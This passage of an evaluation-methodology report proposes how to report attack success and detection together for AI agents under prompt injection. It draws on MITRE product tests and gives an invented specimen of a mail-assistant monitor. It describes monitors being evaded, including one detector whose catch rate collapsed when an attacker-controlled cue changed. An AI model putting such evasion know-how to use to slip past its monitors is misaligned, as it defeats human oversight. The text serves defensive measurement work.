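AI security would need to report more than this reform requires. In membership inference, a record is either a member or not, and the attack either flags it or doesn't. An attack on an agent also either succeeds or fails, and the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) don't show how many successful attacks went unflagged.

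### MITRE's tests of security products

In its ATT&CK Evaluations, MITRE imitates known hacking groups on a test network and records what each company's security product detects or blocks. In earlier rounds, a product could do well by raising alerts about nearly everything. Some products raised thousands of alerts in a single scenario, according to Forrester's *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*. For the 2024 round, MITRE added harmless background activity, counted false positives and published the number of alerts.

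Measuring false positives exposed differences that detection rates had hidden. CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors* quotes William Booth, who ran the evaluations, as saying that some vendors had 100% detection but a false-positive rate of 90%.

The new rates were rough estimates, though. Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024* (2024) reports 20 harmless checks in the detection phase and 30 in the protection phase. A product that raised no false alarms in 20 checks could still have a true FPR of up to about 17%.

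Vendors also kept choosing the most flattering figures. One of the 2025 protection tests contained only harmless activity, and Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that products from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos blocked some of it. Cybereason still advertised perfect scores in detection and protection with no false positives. The company may have been referring to a different part of the evaluation, but a buyer couldn't tell that from the claim.

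Sophos announced 100% detection and said in a footnote that the figure came from the "Configuration Change" run. In the 2024 round, vendors had a day to adjust their products before this kind of retest. CrowdStrike (2025) claimed 100% detection, 100% protection and zero false positives. TechSpective (2025) observes that every well-known vendor finds a way to claim victory each year.

Even alert counts are hard to compare. In 2025, Forrester found that some products raised a handful of alerts per scenario and others raised hundreds. Products with few alerts hadn't necessarily detected less, because some products combine related alerts into one case. MITRE (2025) doesn't rank vendors, and many of the security staff Forrester speaks to struggle to interpret its results.

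In its 2024 round of testing, MITRE used one set of malicious activities to test detection and another to test protection, according to CyberScoop. Buyers therefore couldn't tell whether a product had raised an alert about the attacks it failed to block.

A new British testing programme, PIVOT, may fill this gap. Poireault (2026) reports in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* that the testing firm SE Labs follows each attack from start to finish. It distinguishes between products that only identified the attack, products that detected it but let the attacker go further, and products that interrupted it before serious harm. SE Labs expects to publish results in January 2027.

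### What current proposals cover

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers comparing attack success rates (ASRs) for AI systems define exactly what they are measuring, compare only quantities that mean the same thing, check that complying with the test requests would be harmful, and report the judge's errors separately for each model and attack.

Nguyen and colleagues also want papers to state how many responses, parallel searches and calls to other models an attack used. They recommend sending the plain requests the same number of times, as a baseline, and plotting how the share of requests on which the attack succeeds changes with the number of attempts.

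Measuring how the attack success rate changes with the number of attempts is better than extrapolating from one attempt. In US government tests of agent hijacking, summarised by the machine-learning software company Weights & Biases, repeating the attacks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If attempts were independent and every case had the same 57% chance, two attempts would already have given 82%.

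Maple and colleagues ask for the ASR of every setting tested, the best and the average, and the union coverage described earlier. They also propose a measure of how unrepresentative the best setting is:

variant sensitivity = (best ASR − average ASR) / best ASR

For PAIR on Mistral-7B, this is (69 − 39.7) / 69, or about 0.42. Like the average, it depends on which settings the researchers chose to test.

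Abbasi and colleagues make seven recommendations for detectors that review an agent's actions:

- Report precision at stated prevalences, such as 1% to 10%, with intervals and measures that cover all thresholds.
- Describe the harmless cases, and give the FPR for each kind and the detection rate for each pattern of attack.
- State what share of the tools in the test also appeared in the training data, and include a test with many new tools.
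- Fix thresholds without using the test data.
- Include a simple detector that reads only the text, and vary any cue that attackers control.
- When a detector fails on a second benchmark, check whether it can learn that benchmark at all, and state how the test labels failed attacks.
- Test ready-made monitors under the same rules.

Their own results strongly support the advice about cues. When they changed one feature that attackers control, one detector went from catching 77.1% of hijacked sessions to catching 3.3%. They didn't check whether the altered attacks would still have worked.

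Based on its own hijacking experiments, NIST advises testers to keep shared test frameworks up to date, adapt attacks to new systems, and examine results for individual tasks as well as the average. MeriTalk reports that NIST has also asked companies how they measure the security of agents, so it is still gathering methods for its guidelines.

None of these proposals requires researchers to report attack success and detection together. Chouldechova, Nguyen and Maple and their colleagues address how to measure attack success, and their recommendations don't require any figures on detection. Abbasi and colleagues address detection. They compared flags on successful and failed attacks for one monitor, but their seven recommendations don't include reporting the four counts of success and detection or the time of each alert.

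*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026), a paper on deepfake fraud, comes closer. It proposes measuring the share of attacks prevented, the share of harmless conversations left undisturbed, precision at a stated prevalence, and how early the defence intervenes. A warning does not count if it arrives after the victim has sent the money. But a low prevention rate could mean that the defence missed the attacks, that it warned too late or that people ignored the warnings. Each problem would need a different remedy, so a report should also include the counts behind the rate.

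### A minimum report

The table below combines these proposals with the counts they leave out. The combination is original to this report and is not an existing standard. The example entries are invented and describe a monitor that checks each action of the office manager's mail assistant. During the attack test, the monitor records which actions it flags but does not block them.

| Item | Specimen entry |
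|---|---|
| Threat model | A stranger who knows how the monitor works can email the user. The stranger wants the payroll file to reach an outside address. |
| Unit and attempts | One run of the assistant with one injected email. 100 scenarios, ten attempts at each. |
| Judge and its errors | A program checks whether the file arrived. People rechecked all 100 successes and 300 of the failures and found no mistakes. |
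| Joint counts | See the next table. |
| Observer and time of detection | The monitor's alerts to IT staff, timed against the moment the file left. The assistant's reply also revealed 12 of the 40 unflagged successes to the user. |
| Threshold | The testers fixed it beforehand on 5,000 harmless runs from April, aiming for an FPR of 0.4%. |
| FPR and harmless traffic | 0.5%, or 25 of 5,000 runs on the firm's own mail from May. In 500 of these runs the user really wanted to send a file outside the firm, and they produced 16 of the 25 false alarms. |
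| Fixed or adaptive attacks | Adaptive. Attackers saw after each attempt whether it had worked and whether the monitor had flagged it. |
| Utility | The assistant completed 440 of 500 ordinary tasks with the monitor off and 437 with it blocking. |
| 95% intervals | Undetected success 2.3% to 5.9%, FPR 0.3% to 0.7%. |
| Logs | One line per attempt, with the scenario, the outcome, the monitor's score and the times. The public version omits the attack text. |

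The joint counts separate alerts that came in time from alerts that came too late:

| | Flagged before the file left | Flagged afterwards | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File forwarded | 50 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| File not forwarded | 100 | – | 800 | 900 |

The ASR is 10% and the detection rate is 16%. Those two rates alone are consistent with an undetected success rate anywhere from 0% to 10%, and the counts show that it is 4%. If the monitor had been blocking, the file would still have left in 5% of attempts, made up of the 4% that succeeded undetected and the ten attempts (1%) where the alert came too late. The 28 attempts that neither the monitor nor the reply revealed are 2.8% of the total.

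The threat model has to define which stage of an attack counts as success. In *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual*, tairc objects that an attack success rate can combine cases where a model repeats hostile text, a model proposes an unauthorised action, and an application attempts the action before a policy stops it. In the specimen, an attack succeeds only if the file arrives.

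The interval for undetected success treats the ten attempts at each scenario as related. Treating all 1,000 attempts as independent would give an interval of 3.0% to 5.4%, which is too narrow when a few weak scenarios account for many of the successes.

The logs let readers answer questions the authors didn't think of. For example, the 40 unflagged successes might all come from four scenarios or be spread over 40, and a firm facing persistent attackers would want to know which. Without detailed records, such questions often can't be settled later. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the existing logs weren't enough.

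### Choosing between two defences

Suppose a firm's agents read a million tool outputs a year, 100 of which contain injections. Defence A lets 1% of the injections succeed undetected and has a false positive rate of 2%. Defence B lets 5% succeed undetected and has a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| | Undetected successes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 1 | 19,998 |
| Defence B | 5 | 1,000 |

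A prevents four more compromises than B but raises about 19,000 more false alarms, or about 4,750 for each extra compromise prevented. A is the better choice only if one compromise harms the firm more than about 4,750 false alarms do.

If each false alarm takes five minutes of someone's time at $50 an hour, 4,750 of them cost about $20,000. A leaked payroll file could easily cost more than that, but an injection that puts an advertisement in a summary almost certainly wouldn't.

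The firm should also consider having no defence. Suppose 20 of the 100 injections would then succeed. B would prevent 15 of them, with about 67 false alarms for each one prevented, so it is probably worth having. Compared with no defence, A produces about 1,050 false alarms per compromise prevented. For a firm that could have B instead, this figure greatly understates how many false alarms A adds for each additional compromise it prevents.

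#### When the estimates are uncertain

The break-even figure of 4,750 false alarms is uncertain. If the 1% and the 5% each came from a test with 500 attacks, the 95% interval for their difference would run from about 2 to 6 percentage points, and the break-even figure could be anywhere from roughly 3,000 to 10,000 false alarms.

The calculation also assumes that every correct alert stops the attack. At most 99 of A's roughly 20,000 alerts can be real, or about one in 200, compared with up to 9% of B's. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that only 5.8% of AI-related alerts between February and June 2026 were genuine. The share of real alerts for A would be less than a tenth of that.

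Suppose A only alerts the staff and doesn't block. It flags 19 of the 20 injections that would succeed. If the staff overlook four of those alerts but act on all of B's, each defence ends up with five compromises. If A blocks automatically, nobody has to read the alerts, but the firm's agents lose access to about 20,000 harmless tool outputs a year.

#### When attacks are rarer or more common

With π for prevalence and u for the share of injections that succeed undetected, the general rule is:

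break-even cost in false alarms = (1 − π)(FPR of A − FPR of B) / (π × (u of B − u of A))

The table applies it to the same two defences.

| Injections per million outputs | Extra compromises A prevents | Extra false alarms | Break-even cost of a compromise, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 19,000 | 475,000 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 19,000 | 47,500 |
| 100 | 4 | 18,998 | 4,750 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 18,981 | 475 |
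| 10,000 | 400 | 18,810 | 47 |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly all the traffic in every row is harmless. The benefit of A grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

A firm that doesn't know its prevalence can use the table to find the prevalence above which A saves money. If a compromise would cost the firm $200,000, as much as about 48,000 false alarms at the earlier price, A saves money when there are more than about ten injections per million outputs. The firm then only has to judge whether its prevalence is above or below that level, which is much easier than estimating it precisely.

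### Objections

Some of the extra work is slight, though authors may complain about it. Maple and colleagues argue that researchers who report their best setting must already have run the others, so publishing all the results takes little extra work. Joint counts are also easy to produce when the judge and the detector have both assessed the same attempts, since the testers only have to match the two sets of verdicts.

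False-positive rates and checks on the judge take effort. Someone has to collect harmless traffic and confirm that it is harmless. Forrester reports that MITRE dropped one of its 2025 protection tests because it was hard to tell legitimate administrative work from the attack. Researchers who tested an attack without a detector can write "not measured" in those rows, which takes no extra work and stops readers from assuming that nobody would have noticed the attack.

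A demanding test can also lose its participants. The number of vendors in MITRE's main evaluation fell from 30 in 2023 to 11 in 2025, and Poireault quotes a MITRE executive who conceded that the organisers don't always get the difficulty right. The reasons for the fall are disputed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), three companies that withdrew said they wanted to concentrate on their products, while outside experts suggested the tests had come to look promotional. Academic conferences have an advantage because they could require the counts from every paper they accept.

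A public log that paired the text of each attack with the monitor's score could help attackers, because they could study which wording scored low. Testers can publish the counts without the text and show the full record to a few outsiders. SE Labs plans to do this in PIVOT by giving analysts at Gartner and Forrester the underlying evidence before publication. Whether to publish results for each type of attack is harder to decide, because both defenders and attackers could use them to see where a product is weak. A developer could reasonably withhold those results until it has fixed the weakness.

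When the prevalence of attacks is unknown, a report should not headline a single precision figure, but it should still include the FPR. Abbasi and colleagues calculated precision mostly for attack rates from 1% to 10%, and the size of their test set determined the lower end. Real rates could be far lower. With the TPR, the FPR and the joint counts, readers can calculate precision for any prevalence they find plausible.

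People will also try to game any measure that sells products or gets papers published. Reporting false alarms next to detections exposes the simplest trick, flagging everything. A tester can still choose harmless traffic that is easy to tell from attacks, use weak attackers, or report only the better of two runs. Fixing the threshold and the choice of run beforehand helps with some of this, as does using an independent tester. Attacker strength is the hardest thing for outsiders to check.

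Finally, many buyers would like one score. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a single indicator can hide what each factor contributes, and the equal weights in *SoK*'s ranking of filters show how arbitrary such a score can be. But leaving out a summary also causes problems, as the competing claims of victory after each MITRE round suggest. The firm choosing between A and B also relied on one number, but it supplied the prevalence and the cost of a compromise itself. A report could publish a similar score if it stated both assumptions and included the counts, so that a firm with different costs could recalculate it.
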